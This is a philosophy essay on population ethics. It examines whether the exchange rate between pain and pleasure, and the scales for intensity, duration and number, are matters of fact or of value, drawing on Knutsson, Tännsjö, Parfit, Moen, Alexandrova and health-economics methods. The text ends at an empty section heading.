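# Weighing pain against pleasure when valuing the future: matters of fact and matters of value

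## What has to be scaled, and what would make it a matter of fact

The question of which possible future is better, and by how much, comes up in population ethics, in arguments about human extinction, and in decisions about how much to spend now for people who will live later. Philosophers call a theory of which outcomes are better than others an *axiology*. An axiology leaves open what anyone ought to do. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen (2023) compares histories that share the actual past but differ in whether humanity dies out by some future date. Mogensen assumes only that the comparison has some bearing on how people should act. A person could judge a future bad on balance and still see strong reasons not to prevent it. For example, Mogensen (2022) points out in *The weight of suffering* that humanity may be worth conserving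 for reasons unrelated to how happy its members are.

Opinions on the human future differ widely. In 2011, Derek Parfit leaned towards thinking that the good would outweigh the bad, though he claimed only that our descendants *might* make the future very good. David Benatar holds that it would be better if there were no more people, and no more conscious life at all. Some of this disagreement is presumably about what will happen, but the rest would remain even if both sides had the same forecast.

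Suppose we had a complete record of everyone who would live in each future, how long each would live, and what each would feel from moment to moment. The record would not be enough to rank the futures. As Southan writes in *Summary: The weight of suffering*, even if we knew exactly how much happiness and suffering a future holds, we would still have to decide how to weigh one against the other. That decision is an example of a *scaling choice*, a rule for how value grows with intensity, duration or number of beings, or for how much pain counts against pleasure. Ranking the futures from this record requires such a choice in four places.

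The most familiar of them is the *exchange rate*, meaning how much pleasure it takes to make up for a given amount of pain. David Althaus, in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, proposes estimating people's rates with questions roughly like this one. What is the smallest X for which you would create a world where X people live in a utopian civilisation, kind, intelligent and free of involuntary suffering, while 100 others suffer extremely? Some people might say a thousand, some a trillion, and some that no number is large enough. One person may also have several rates. Althaus imagines Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only in exchange for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for one hour of flourishing.

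A rate of any kind presupposes that pains and pleasures have sizes, so intensity needs a scale too. If Ann's suffering has size 2, and Ben, Chloe and Diana each have happiness of size 1, the group comes out at −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1, slightly better than nothing. Simon Knutsson (2016), who gives this sum in the essay *Measuring Happiness and Suffering*, notes how much it takes for granted: a *ratio scale*, which is a scale with a true zero on which "twice as much" has meaning, as it has for length, and moreover the same scale for all four people and for both kinds of feeling. (Knutsson doubts that any such scale exists.)

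Duration also has to be scaled. The natural rule is to multiply, so that an hour of toothache is twice as bad as half an hour, but that rule is a choice and others are possible. The same is true for the number of beings. If value rises in proportion to the resources that a civilisation puts to good use, it depends almost entirely on numbers. On that view, Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* estimates that an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value within reach, because people could affect 20 billion galaxies. If value levels off instead, the same society might already be close to the best possible.

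### Factual claims and normative claims

To tell whether these choices are discoveries or decisions, it helps to separate two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether a claim is factual or normative. A *factual claim* is about how things are, and can be true or false without any judgement of what is good or bad. A *normative claim* is about what is good, bad or worth choosing.

The word "hedonism" covers both a claim of fact and a claim of value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* explains. Psychological hedonism is the claim that only pleasure or pain motivates people. Ethical hedonism is the claim that only pleasure has value and only pain has disvalue. Jeremy Bentham asserted both in the first two sentences of one book. Evidence bears on the psychological claim. A soldier who chooses a painful death to save comrades looks like a counterexample, and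 psychologists could in principle find out whether a hidden hope of pleasure motivated the choice. If they found no such hope, and also found that people pursue knowledge and fame for their own sake, psychological hedonism would be false, but ethical hedonism could still be true.

Some words for feelings are factual and others are evaluative. "Pleasure", "pain", "happiness" and "suffering" are usually factual terms for feeling good or bad. *Welfare*, or well-being, is an evaluative term for how well or badly a life or an experience goes for the one who has it. Woodard's *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being* illustrates the difference with Laila, who breaks her arm on Tuesday and is in pain. Her pain is distinct from its making her life worse than it would have been with some neutral feature in its place. Both are distinct from how her life is going overall, which may be well, even on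 Tuesday. The size of a pain, the amount by which it lowers someone's welfare and the amount by which it makes the world worse are therefore three different quantities, and a person who agrees about the first can dispute the other two.

Althaus applies the same division to valuing the long-term future, using two ratios. The expected ratio is a forecast of how much good the future will hold for each unit of bad. The normative ratio is how much a unit of bad counts against a unit of good. Two people might both expect a thousand units of good for every unit of bad. If one of them counts a unit of bad as heavily as 100 units of good, the future is worth 1,000 − 100 = 900, which makes it well worth having. If the other uses a ratio of 10,000 to 1, its value is 1,000 − 10,000 = −9,000. Because they already share a forecast, learning more about the future could resolve their disagreement only by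 changing that forecast.

The division between fact and value is not quite clean, because a forecast of "goods" depends on what the forecaster counts as good. Althaus compares a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure and suffering with an AI that wants many paperclips and few spam emails. The utilitarian expects a thousand times as much good as bad, and the AI expects ten times as much bad as good, though they may agree on every detail of what will happen. Still, it matters in practice whether two people disagree about facts or values. Someone whose forecast is far from everybody else's has a reason to suspect a bias and move towards the others. Althaus finds it much less clear that someone with an unusual normative ratio has the same reason to move.

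### A normative claim need not be arbitrary

The other question is whether a normative claim can be justified or whether people merely adopt it. If the exchange rate is a matter of value, it does not follow that it is a matter of taste, or that one number is as good as another.

Moral realists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines them, think that "Nigel has a moral obligation to keep his promise" purports to report a fact just as "Nyx is a black cat" does, and that some moral claims are true. A realist could therefore say that it takes at least forty hours of a certain pleasure to make up for an hour of a certain pain, that this is entirely a claim about value, and that anyone who says twenty is mistaken. Realists do speak of "moral facts", but on the definitions above these are still normative, since nobody can state them without judging something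 good or bad. A right answer also doesn't have to be precise. Parfit thought that the relative value of pleasures and pains was very imprecise, but that people can still often correctly believe that a particular pleasure is greater than a particular pain.

Anti-realists deny the realist's claim in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* says that error theorists view morality roughly as atheists view religion. They think people who call stealing wrong are trying to say something true, but nothing in the world makes it true. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but deny that they are objective, much like Hamlet's line that thinking makes things good or bad. If either group is right, there may be no exchange rate between pain and pleasure to discover, and anyone who needs one would have to choose it.

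Even so, people can have reasons for the rate they adopt. Brian Tomasik, an anti-realist who writes about suffering, is open about choosing the numbers: "It's my party, and I'll use the numbers I want to." But on Knutsson's account, Tomasik bases them on reports from people who have suffered severely, findings about nervous systems and memories of similar pains, and gives reasons for them that others may or may not find compelling. Knutsson holds that such judgements can be better or worse even if none of them is true. A person can improve them by gathering the relevant information, thinking through the scenarios and keeping the answers consistent. These requirements rule out some rates but still allow a wide range.

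Tomasik also replies, half-seriously, that anyone who wants an objective measure can ask for Tomasik's opinion and record the answer. A neuroscientist might in principle even read that opinion from Tomasik's brain. Either method would establish a fact about Tomasik, but it would not turn the rate into a fact about pain. Surveys of the sort Althaus proposes would likewise show only what rates people hold, however many people answered.

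A factual claim can be impossible to check, as may be true of claims about what a fish feels while it dies from a change of pressure, and a normative claim can be about as secure as anything people believe, such as the claim that it is bad to torture someone for fun. So for each of the four scales, whether it is a matter of fact or value is a separate question from whether anyone can give good grounds for an answer.

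For the exchange rate there are three positions on the first of those questions.

- **The rate is a psychological fact.** Pains and pleasures come in amounts that an observer could in principle count, and a pleasure makes up for a pain when there is at least as much of it. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a classical utilitarian, hopes in this way to spell out what makes the world better "in purely empirical terms".
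- **The rate is a value judgement.** To call a pain greater than a pleasure is just to judge that the pain is worse than the pleasure is good, and no separate psychological fact lies behind the judgement. Thomas Hurka puts this into the mouth of an imagined objector, and Knutsson largely agrees with the objector.
- **The rate has parts of both kinds.** How much pain and pleasure there is is a fact, and how heavily each amount counts is a judgement of value. Jamie Mayerfeld takes this view, and judges suffering to be more bad than an equal amount of happiness is good.

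The first position is not purely factual. Even if Tännsjö could count the units, the claim that one unit of pleasure cancels one unit of pain would still be about value, and Mayerfeld could accept the count but reject that claim. Both realists and anti-realists can hold the second position. Parfit holds it, and his example is enduring intense cold on a mountain's summit for the sake of a sublime view. In his sense, the pleasure is greater than the pain if there is reason to choose having both over having neither. He calls this sense of "greater" normative and thinks that such claims can be true.

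The dispute between the second and third positions is partly over whether a person can judge how much pleasure or pain there is separately from how much it matters. Woodard tried to do this with thirty minutes in a warm bath and thirty minutes of being cold, matched as well as possible for intensity, and asked whether adding both to a life would leave it better, worse or the same. Woodard could not answer confidently, and suspected that the judgement of how much pleasure there was already reflected a judgement of how much it was worth.

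If that suspicion is right in general, it undermines the usual distinction between utilitarians who give equal weight to happiness and suffering and those who give suffering more. In a companion essay, *What Is the Difference Between Weak Negative and Non-Negative Ethical Views?*, Knutsson (2016) argues that both may give equal weight to what they see but see different amounts. Suppose one observer puts a certain agony at 5 units and counts each unit double, while another puts it at 10 and counts each unit once. Both subtract 10 from the value of the world, and if amounts are not facts, nothing makes either description the correct one. In practice, an observer may also count the same conviction twice, by raising the estimate to 10 because the agony is so awful and then doubling it because suffering matters more.

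### Three futures

Three imagined futures, Empty, Small and Vast, help show what each choice does. Empty has no sentient beings. Small has 10 billion lives, somewhat more than the number of people alive now, and Vast has 10<sup>16</sup>, a million times as many. In both populated futures, one life in a thousand is miserable and the rest are happy.

| Future | Lives | Happy lives | Miserable lives |
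|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 10 billion | 9.99 billion | 10 million |
| Vast | 10<sup>16</sup> | 9.99 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> |

Small and Vast have the same proportions of happy and miserable lives, but Vast has a thousand times as many miserable lives as Small has lives in total. Empty also differs from a world without humans, because it has nobody left to feel anything. Mogensen notes that an engineered pandemic that killed every person would probably spare distantly related animals, which would still feel pain and pleasure.

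Vast is not large by the standards of this literature. Southan cites an estimate by Toby Newberry that puts the expected number of future people at 10<sup>25</sup> or more on conservative assumptions, which is a billion times the population of Vast. Such numbers are more plausible if minds can run on computers, because people could copy those minds cheaply and reliably, as Mogensen notes with reference to work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Digital minds might also have experiences that no biological creature can have, so their lives could be far better or far worse than any lived so far.

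Provisionally, let a happy life count +1, a miserable life −1 and Empty 0. This scoring assumes that every life has a zero level, above which it is worth living and below which it is not, and that someone has already combined all the moments of a life, with their various intensities and durations, into a single number. It also assumes that all happy lives are equally happy and all miserable lives equally miserable.

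Two of the three figures, 0 and +1, only set a zero point and a unit. Choosing them commits nobody to much, just as with calling the freezing point of water 0 degrees and the boiling point 100. Forethought likewise gives extinction the value 0, and gives 1 to a future about as good as humanity could realistically hope for. A future then has the value 0.5 if it is exactly as good as an even chance of one or the other. But once 0 and +1 are set, the third figure is no longer a free choice. Writing −1 for a miserable life means claiming that one happy life makes up for it, and that is the claim most in need of questioning. Someone who thinks it takes a hundred happy lives would have to write −100, and someone who thinks no number of happy lives is enough could not write any finite number.

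## Putting pain and pleasure on one scale

Scoring a happy life +1 and a miserable life −1 presupposes that happiness and misery share a unit, and an example with four people shows how much depends on this. In Knutsson's sum, −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1, Ann suffers and Ben, Chloe and Diana are happy. The choice of unit is arbitrary, like the choice between inches and centimetres. Halving the unit doubles every number, so the total becomes −4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 2. The total is positive in any shared unit.

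Now suppose that there is one ratio scale for suffering and another for happiness, and that nothing connects them. Ann may then suffer twice as much as somebody else, and Ben may be as happy as Chloe, but there is no fact about how Ann's suffering compares with Ben's happiness. We can therefore halve the unit of suffering without changing the unit of happiness. This doubles Ann's number from −2 to −4 and leaves the other three unchanged, so the total goes from −2 + 3 = 1 to −4 + 3 = −1. Both sums correctly describe the same feelings in the same four people, so the sign of the total is meaningless.

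If H is total happiness and S is total suffering, each in its own units, the balance is H − kS, where k converts units of suffering into units of happiness, as 2.54 converts inches into centimetres. For Ann's group, H is 3 and S is 2, so the balance is positive if k is below 1.5 and negative if it is above. Small and Vast each have 999 happy lives for every miserable one, so if we count in lives, the balance changes sign at k = 999. The value of k is fixed when happiness and suffering are measured on a shared scale, but not when they are measured on separate ones.

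Adding up different people's happiness also requires a common scale. If Ben and Chloe each had a private scale, making their units ten times as large would reduce each of their scores from 1 to 0.1. The total would then fall from 1 to −2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 1 = −0.8, even though nobody's happiness had changed.

The scale also needs a true zero. The Celsius scale lacks one, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. If the zero of feeling were equally arbitrary, anyone could move it up by one unit, which would lower everyone's number by 1 and change the total to −3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = −3. This would not affect a comparison of two situations involving the same four people, since both totals would fall by 4. But futures differ in how many beings they contain. Moving the zero up by one unit lowers the total for Small by 10 billion and the total for Vast by 10<sup>16</sup>, and leaves the total for Empty unchanged.

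Rough comparisons would be enough for this, such as knowing that Ann suffers about ten times as much as Ben is happy. But if we could only rank feelings from worst to best, we couldn't add them up. Knutsson mentions two writers who have tried to build a utilitarianism on rankings alone. Joseph Mendola arrives at a rule of improving the worst moment of experience in the world, and Russell Hardin concludes that such a theory will often have no implications for policy.

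Many people doubt that feelings have enough structure for us to calculate a net balance of pleasure and pain. Nineteenth-century utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick do not seem to have worried about comparing one person's happiness with another's, but in the twentieth century most economists came to think such comparisons impossible or unscientific. Yew-Kwang Ng, an economist who disagrees, quotes a textbook as saying that "no one really believes that we can actually measure utils," the units of utility. Ng finds the same doubt very common among psychologists and sociologists who study happiness. The economists' view is weaker evidence than it seems, because by "utility" they usually mean a number that describes someone's choices, not how good or bad the person feels.

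### Counting the smallest noticeable differences

Someone who thinks that a shared scale exists has to explain what one unit of it is. The best-known proposal goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 suggested counting the smallest increments of pleasure that a person can perceive. If a person's state slowly improves from neutral, each difference they notice counts as one unit of pleasure. If it worsens, each difference they notice counts as one unit of displeasure. Every unit has the same weight, in either direction and for everybody. So if Ann is 200 units below neutral, and Ben, Chloe and Diana are each 100 above it, the total is +100, and the proposal doesn't allow anyone to double Ann's number.

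Noticing is a slightly awkward basis for a unit, because differences too small to notice can add up. Suppose a person notices no difference between states A and B, or between B and C, but finds C worse than A. If "no noticeable difference" meant "equally bad", A and B would be equally bad, and so would B and C, but A and C would not. Tännsjö, who developed Edgeworth's idea, avoids this problem by comparing both states with a third. C is noticeably worse than A but not than B, so B must be slightly worse than A. Tännsjö counts these "sub-noticeable" differences as well.

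Lars Bergström thought that, from a strictly utilitarian point of view, counting in minimal units was the most acceptable method available. Knutsson rejects the method but praises Tännsjö for making clear what there is to add up. Knutsson's main objection is that some people are better than others at telling experiences apart. Suppose that Adam perceives twice as many increments of displeasure as Bob. Adam may suffer twice as much, or he may only be better at distinguishing similar experiences, as a trained taster can distinguish more wines than other people without enjoying them more.

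Tännsjö's first response is to accept the result. He says that classical utilitarians are willing to let people who notice finer differences count for more, and that anyone who finds this unfair is objecting to hedonistic utilitarianism, not to the unit. This seems too quick, because someone could be convinced that only pleasure and pain matter and still deny that Adam has twice as much pain. Tännsjö also answers more directly that once sub-noticeable differences count, Bob no longer loses out by being bad at noticing, since comparisons with third states reveal the differences he misses. If Bob still has fewer units, that is because he has less sensibility, which *should* make a difference if pleasure and displeasure are what matter.

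The answer works if every increment is the same size. But Bob might have a few large increments that cover the same range as many of Adam's small ones, and counting them would not reveal the difference. Tännsjö can stipulate that all increments are equal, but this has odd results for minds unlike ours. Suppose a mild toothache lies 50 increments below neutral for a human being, and somebody designs a mind that divides a similar ache into a million. By the count, one such toothache would be as bad as 20,000 human ones. Knutsson is reluctant to say that such a mind would feel vastly more in any sense that matters morally.

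The count may not be free of value judgements either. Someone who reports that a state has become just noticeably more unpleasant may be judging it to be worse, not just noticing a change. In practice, nobody knows how many increments of displeasure a person on fire goes through, or an antelope while a predator eats it, let alone a digital mind thousands of years from now. People can still make guesses in terms of increments, but they are then using them more to think about suffering than to measure it.

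### Reading the amounts from a brain

Edgeworth also imagined a "hedonimeter", an instrument that would register pleasure directly. Suppose neuroscientists had a perfect one. It records an activity of 80 in one circuit while Ann suffers, and an activity of 40 in a different circuit while Ben enjoys a meal. They can convert these readings to −2 and +1 only if someone has already decided that Ann's suffering at 80 is twice as great as Ben's happiness at 40. A different calibration would turn the same readings into −4 and +1. Bergström objected on these grounds that what he called science fiction methods presuppose the answer they are meant to give.

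To pick out the brain quantity that measures how much Ann suffers, a scientist needs some prior idea of what an amount of suffering is. Thermometers might seem to be a counterexample, because their inventors also started from crude judgements of hot and cold, and physicists later understood temperature well enough to correct those judgements. Neuroscientists might likewise find a single quantity that rises with every pleasure and falls with every pain. But brains have many measurable quantities, from the amount of a neurotransmitter to the number of active cells, and two of them could easily give different ratios between Ann and Ben. A scientist who already had an idea of what an amount of suffering is, such as Tännsjö's, could use a hedonometer to help extend it to new cases or expose inconsistencies in it.

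### Whether "greater" already means "worse"

Suppose someone claims that the pain of a migraine is greater than the pleasure of a good concert. We can compare the pain of two migraines because they feel alike and one is simply more of the same. A migraine and a concert have no such feeling in common. The natural way to defend the claim is to point out that the concert would not be worth the migraine. According to the sceptical argument, the claim means nothing more than this, so the defence is not evidence of a further fact about amounts.

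Philosophers have put the argument in different ways. James Griffin suggested in 1979 that, in many situations, judging a certain happiness to be as large as a certain unhappiness amounts to being indifferent to having both. As the happiness increases, we start to call it greater at the point where we start to prefer the combination. Parfit's account of the cold summit, in *On What Matters*, appeals to reasons instead of preferences, and Hurka's imagined objector denies that any psychological fact lies behind the comparison. Two people who would make different trades might both be right about their own case on Griffin's version, while on Parfit's one of them may be mistaken. But on all three versions, there is no amount that an observer could find first and evaluate afterwards.

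Knutsson, who accepts the argument for cases such as far-future populations, compares pleasure and pain with close friendship, which may be good for people, and being deceived, which may be bad for them. It hardly makes sense to say that the extent of someone's close friendships is five times the extent to which others are deceiving them. Happiness and suffering might differ in the same way, even if each has its own scale.

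A defender of the common scale may object that this proves too much. When we compare a migraine with a broken toe, we also rely on memory, introspection or a sense of which we would rather avoid, and few people conclude that pains have no sizes relative to each other. The defender can say that we can use the same methods to compare pains with pleasures. This is a fair challenge, but comparing pains with pleasures takes an extra step. Two people might agree about the relative sizes of all pains, and about the relative sizes of all pleasures, and still disagree about how much pleasure makes up for a given pain.

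Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, answers the sceptic by contrasting pleasure with beauty. We can sensibly ask whether a pleasure gets better at the same rate as it gets more intense, so intensity must be something other than goodness. It is pointless to ask how the value of beauty changes as an object becomes more beautiful, because "beautiful" is already a term of praise. Mathison also borrows two observations from Hurka. The first is that people readily understand the claim that the pain of torture is more intense than the pleasure of a jelly bean, whereas nobody can compare the mass of a rock with the height of a giraffe. The second is that pleasures and pains of similar intensity seem to take up similar amounts of our attention.

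The jelly bean example is a weak challenge to the sceptic, because torture is also vastly worse than a jelly bean is good. Cases in the middle are a better test, such as the warm bath and the cold, where Woodard suspected that people had already made a judgement of worth. Attention is more promising, because a psychologist could measure it without asking anyone what is good, for example by testing how badly people do mental arithmetic during a massage and during a headache. But how much attention a feeling takes up can differ from how good or bad it is. An itch can be very distracting and hardly bad at all, and deep contentment may leave someone free to think about other things. Anyone who uses attention as the unit of feeling therefore has to argue that it is the right one.

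### What remains of the dispute over symmetry

If the sceptic is right, people who hold *symmetric views*, which give equal amounts of happiness and suffering equal weight, and people who hold *asymmetric views*, which give suffering more weight, may disagree only about the amounts, like the two observers who put the same agony at 5 units and at 10. Knutsson extends the point to happiness with an example in which two observers consider the same six people, three suffering and three happy. The observers agree on every detail of the six people's mental states, on who is worse off than whom, and on giving equal amounts equal weight, but they disagree about where the six belong on the scale. One says that a researcher who has just made the discovery of a lifetime is as happy as a person on the verge of suicide is miserable. The other says that the researcher's happiness is far too small, and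 that only a heroin rush, or a joy that no human being has ever felt, would match that misery.

A change of scale can also turn a more complicated view into a simpler one. Suppose one observer gives three pains the sizes 1, 2 and 3 and thinks badness grows with the square of size, so their badness is 1, 4 and 9. Another observer gives the same pains the sizes 1, 4 and 9 and thinks badness is proportional to size. The two will agree about every choice. Tännsjö thinks prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, similarly risks counting a conviction twice. Unless well-being is an empirical notion, our estimate of how badly off someone is probably already includes that extra weight.

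Some thinkers have taken this to be a problem only for those who give suffering more weight. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Toby Ord suspects that their view is incoherent, because happiness and suffering have no natural common unit. He can think of two ways to supply one. If the unit is moral value, a unit of each counts equally by definition, so nobody can weight suffering more. If the unit is a feeling's contribution to someone's wellbeing, extra weight for suffering is possible, but it can require opposing a trade that benefits everyone. Suppose that everyone would like to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 of happiness. Anybody who counts suffering ten times as heavily must score the result 10 − 50 = −40 and oppose the trade.

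Knutsson replies that giving pain and pleasure equal weight requires a common unit just as much as giving them unequal weight does. The claim that a unit of suffering counts exactly as much as a unit of happiness is no clearer than the claim that it counts double. Equality is not the obvious default either. Mathison quotes G. E. Moore's remark that we have "no reason whatever to assume" that pain is precisely as great an evil as pleasure is a good.

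If there were a factual unit of intensity, Ord's opponents would also have a way to answer him. Knutsson distinguishes two steps, the first from feelings to a person's well-being and the second from well-being to the value of the world. Suffering could gain its extra weight at either step. Take a pleasure and a pain that both have intensity 10. The pain might lower the person's well-being by 20 while the pleasure raises it by 10. Or each might change well-being by 10, with losses counting double when we evaluate the world. Either way, the world is worse by 10. But a trade can be good for everyone and bad for the world only if the extra weight comes in at the second step. If it comes in at the first, as Mathison thinks it does, then accepting the pain in exchange for the pleasure makes the person worse off.

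In a short video reply to Ord, Benthamite proposes units of happiness and suffering that involve no value judgement. One unit of happiness is the happiness of the happiest brain that could be built from a certain number of elementary particles, and one unit of suffering is the suffering of the brain that suffers most, built from the same number. The claim that it takes two units of happiness to make up for one of suffering would then be meaningful.

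This unit makes the claim meaningful, but other units would too, and they would give different weights. Mathison believes that the worst pains are far more intense than any pleasure, since a massage eventually stops being pleasant, while more burns just hurt more. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* mentions Epicurean views on which pleasure reaches its limit once all pain is gone, so that it makes little sense to call the best pleasure and the worst suffering equally intense. If the most miserable brain feels three times as intensely as the happiest one, someone who gives equal weight to equal intensities will give suffering three times the weight per particle. That person's view is symmetric per unit of intensity but asymmetric per particle.

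### A single dimension of feeling

One argument against a common scale is that feelings differ so much. Fred Feldman contrasts the warm, drowsy pleasure of lying on a beach with the pleasure of a cold beer on a hot day, and headaches, guilt and boredom have no obvious quality in common either. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Moen (2012) argues that feelings can be this varied and still lie on one scale. On Moen's view, *dimensionalism*, pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a dimension along which experiences vary, rather than particular sensations. Moen uses Shelly Kagan's analogy with loudness. A symphony, falling rain and a bird's song sound nothing alike, but each has a volume, and the volume is not an additional sound.

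Bentham seems to have thought of a pleasure as two experiences, a sensation with its own character and a uniform feeling of pleasure that accompanies it. Moen finds this hard to reconcile with experience. Someone who jams a finger feels a single pain in the finger, not a neutral sensation plus a general drop in mood. Someone who eats chocolate while pinching a finger can feel mild pleasure and mild pain at once, which is puzzling if both are levels of one general feeling. Dimensionalism avoids both difficulties. It also explains why pain is the opposite of pleasure. Klocksiem (2010), in *Pleasure, Desire and Oppositeness*, points out that this is hard to understand if they are simply two sensations.

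So there are good grounds for a single ordering of feelings with a neutral point somewhere in it. In Moen's example of eating bread, the first four slices are pleasant, the next two are neutral, and after the seventh it becomes painful. But Ann's sum requires more than an ordering. We can know that the first slice is better than the sixth, and the sixth better than the ninth, without knowing whether the first is as far above neutral as the ninth is below it. Moen establishes that pleasures and pains differ in terms of more and less, but we still need a common unit for them, as metres are for heights above sea level and depths below it.

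Ng argues from evolutionary fitness that happiness, meaning the excess of good feeling over bad, has a ratio scale that is comparable between individuals. Moen offers the related speculation that pleasure and pain may be as old as consciousness, because consciousness could only have helped animals survive by making some experiences attractive and others repellent.

If feelings evolved to guide action, we should expect them to be comparable within one animal, since an animal that must either push through thorns or miss a meal has to weigh pain against pleasure. But natural selection would have fitted the weights to each species' way of life. For an animal that rarely survives an injury, it might be best if pain overrode almost every pleasure. Evolution therefore gives us reason to believe that each animal acts on an exchange rate between the two, but much less reason to think that Ann's unit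 is the same size as Ben's or a fish's.

### Even gambles

Another proposal uses people's choices to fix the unit. It counts a unit of happiness and a unit of suffering as equal if someone is indifferent between leaving things as they are and tossing a coin for one or the other. Suppose Ben is indifferent to a coin toss between a massage and an hour's headache. The massage then counts +1 and the headache −1. With a migraine in place of the headache, Ben is indifferent when there is a 9 in 10 chance of the massage and a 1 in 10 chance of the migraine. If the migraine has size *m*, then 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × *m*, so *m* is 9. Enough questions of this kind would put all of Ben's pleasures and pains on one scale.

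The answers would be facts about Ben's preferences, although the 9 might partly reflect a dislike of gambling. Whether they would also be facts about amounts of feeling depends on what pleasure is. Chris Heathwood holds that a sensation is a pleasure if and only if the person who has it desires it for its own sake. If so, the strength of the desire could be the amount of pleasure, and the gambles would measure roughly the right thing. Moen thinks we want pancakes because they taste good, not the other way around. A pleasant surprise can also delight someone who had no time to form a desire. If Moen is right, a feeling has a strength of its own, which people's preferences may not match.

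We also cannot tell from the gambles how much of a person's answer reflects the intensity of an experience and how much reflects the weight they give it. Suppose Ben finds the migraine three times as intense as the massage, but thinks pain matters three times as much as equally intense pleasure. Chloe finds the migraine nine times as intense and gives pain and pleasure equal weight. They accept the same gambles, so both get the number 9. The method makes a unit of suffering cancel a unit of happiness by definition. This has the same effect as using moral value as the unit, because nobody can state in the method's terms the view that suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness.

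Gambles also do not connect one person's scale with another's. If all of Ben's pleasures and pains became ten times as strong overnight, both sides of every gamble would grow by the same factor and Ben would choose as before. So we cannot tell from Ben's choices whether Ben's unit is ten times the size of Chloe's. Knutsson, reporting an argument of this kind, notes that there is no "super subject" who experiences both Ann's suffering and Ben's happiness and could choose between them.

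So we do learn a fact from the reply, but it is a fact about preference. To draw a conclusion about value, we have to add that what is good for people is what they prefer for themselves, or at least that their preferences are good evidence of what is good for them. Many people find this assumption reasonable, but it is a normative claim. It also leaves open whose preferences should decide when one person would risk an hour of agony for a month of joy and another would not.

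### Claims that are empirical and evaluative at once

Someone who doubts that happiness comes in amounts can compare options without adding. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart suggested imagining the total consequences of each option and asking which a benevolent person would prefer. Bergström objected that this hardly seems utilitarian, since the preferred situation may not have the most happiness. Knutsson answers that the objection loses its force if there is no greatest amount of happiness.

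Psychologists mostly use another method. They assume there is something unobservable, such as satisfaction or anxiety, devise a measure of it, and check whether the measure varies as expected with behaviour, circumstances and other measures. Knutsson grants that this might even produce a ratio scale, but doubts that it would help, because a measure can vary as expected without tracking what matters morally.

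Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, views such research more favourably and calls its results *mixed claims*. A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is an example. Researchers can test it and may find it false, but first they have to decide whether well-being consists in a good balance of emotions, satisfaction with one's life or functioning well, and that is partly a decision about what is good for people. The same analysis fits the claim that Small contains more happiness than suffering. Evidence about the lives in Small is relevant, but nobody can assess the claim without a unit, and every unit proposed so far seems to need some judgement about what counts.

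Ernest Nagel wanted to keep value judgements out of science by making such claims conditional, as in "if well-being is a good balance of emotions, then long commutes reduce it." Scientists could test this claim without endorsing its definition of well-being. Alexandrova objects that somebody must still choose which of the many possible definitions to study, and that similar choices arise at every stage of research. Separating questions of value from questions of fact would also waste what scientists learn about values from facts. For instance, developmental psychologists came to think attachment was crucial to a child's well-being because they knew what growing up in institutions did to orphans.

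Alexandrova instead proposes three rules. Researchers should state the value judgements behind their measures, check whether a finding holds under each of the competing values, and submit the choice between those values to public deliberation if it does not. Some findings do depend on that choice. For example, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found in 2010 that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether economic growth makes people better off depends on which of the two is measured.

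By comparison, the balance in Small is positive for every k below 999, so people who disagree about whether k is 1, 10 or 100 can all accept that it is positive. Nagel's conditionals are more useful here than they are for well-being in general, because so much of the disagreement is about one number. They do not help with people who put k above 999, or who think that no number is high enough. Using them also requires that someone has already sorted the lives into happy and miserable ones.

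Alexandrova's model for handling disagreements that remain after the check is a consultation that the UK's Office for National Statistics held between 2010 and 2012. The office published possible measures of national well-being, asked the public what was missing, and settled on a mixture of subjective and objective indicators. People have some reason to trust a measure produced this way, even though their agreement does not make it correct. But Alexandrova wants the deliberation to include a sample of the people the measure will affect, and almost none of the people who would live in Vast exist yet.

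## Finding out how strong pains and pleasures are

When people put up with a pain for the sake of something good, their choice shows something about how they weigh the two. Health economists have asked people about such trades for decades, because they have to compare treatments that relieve suffering with treatments that lengthen life. The answers may help in estimating k, the number of units of happiness that make up for one unit of suffering.

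In a *time trade-off*, respondents imagine living for ten years in a state of ill health, such as constant back pain, and say how many years in full health would be as good. If someone answers seven, the state has a value of 0.7 for that person, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. In a *standard gamble*, respondents choose between living in the state and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills them at once. If they find the two options equally good when the treatment has a 70 per cent chance of success, the value is again 0.7.

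Researchers have to ask a different question about states so bad that people would rather die than live in them. Suppose Dana is indifferent between dying now and living for ten more years, two in severe pain and then eight in full health. If a healthy year has the value 1, death has the value 0, and a year of the pain has the value v, then 2v + 8 = 0, so v is −4. By Dana's answer, four healthy years make up for one year of severe pain.

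The calculation assumes that two years of pain are twice as bad as one, and that it makes no difference whether the bad years come first or last. It also measures pain against healthy life rather than against pleasure. If an ordinary healthy year feels a tenth as good as a year of the greatest happiness Dana can imagine, the same answer implies that 0.4 years of that happiness would make up for a year of pain. Dana may also want the eight healthy years for reasons that have little to do with feeling good, such as seeing a child grow up.

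A few extreme answers can also dominate an average. Someone who would accept at most three months of the pain in return for nine years and nine months of health gives the pain a value of −39. When health economists drew up a set of values for Britain in the 1990s, they rescaled the negative answers so that none could fall below −1. Their formula turns Dana's −4 into −0.8, which would mean that less than one healthy year makes up for a year of severe pain, although Dana's answer implied four. The limit kept the averages manageable, but the economists did not derive it from what people said.

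### Why the answers shift

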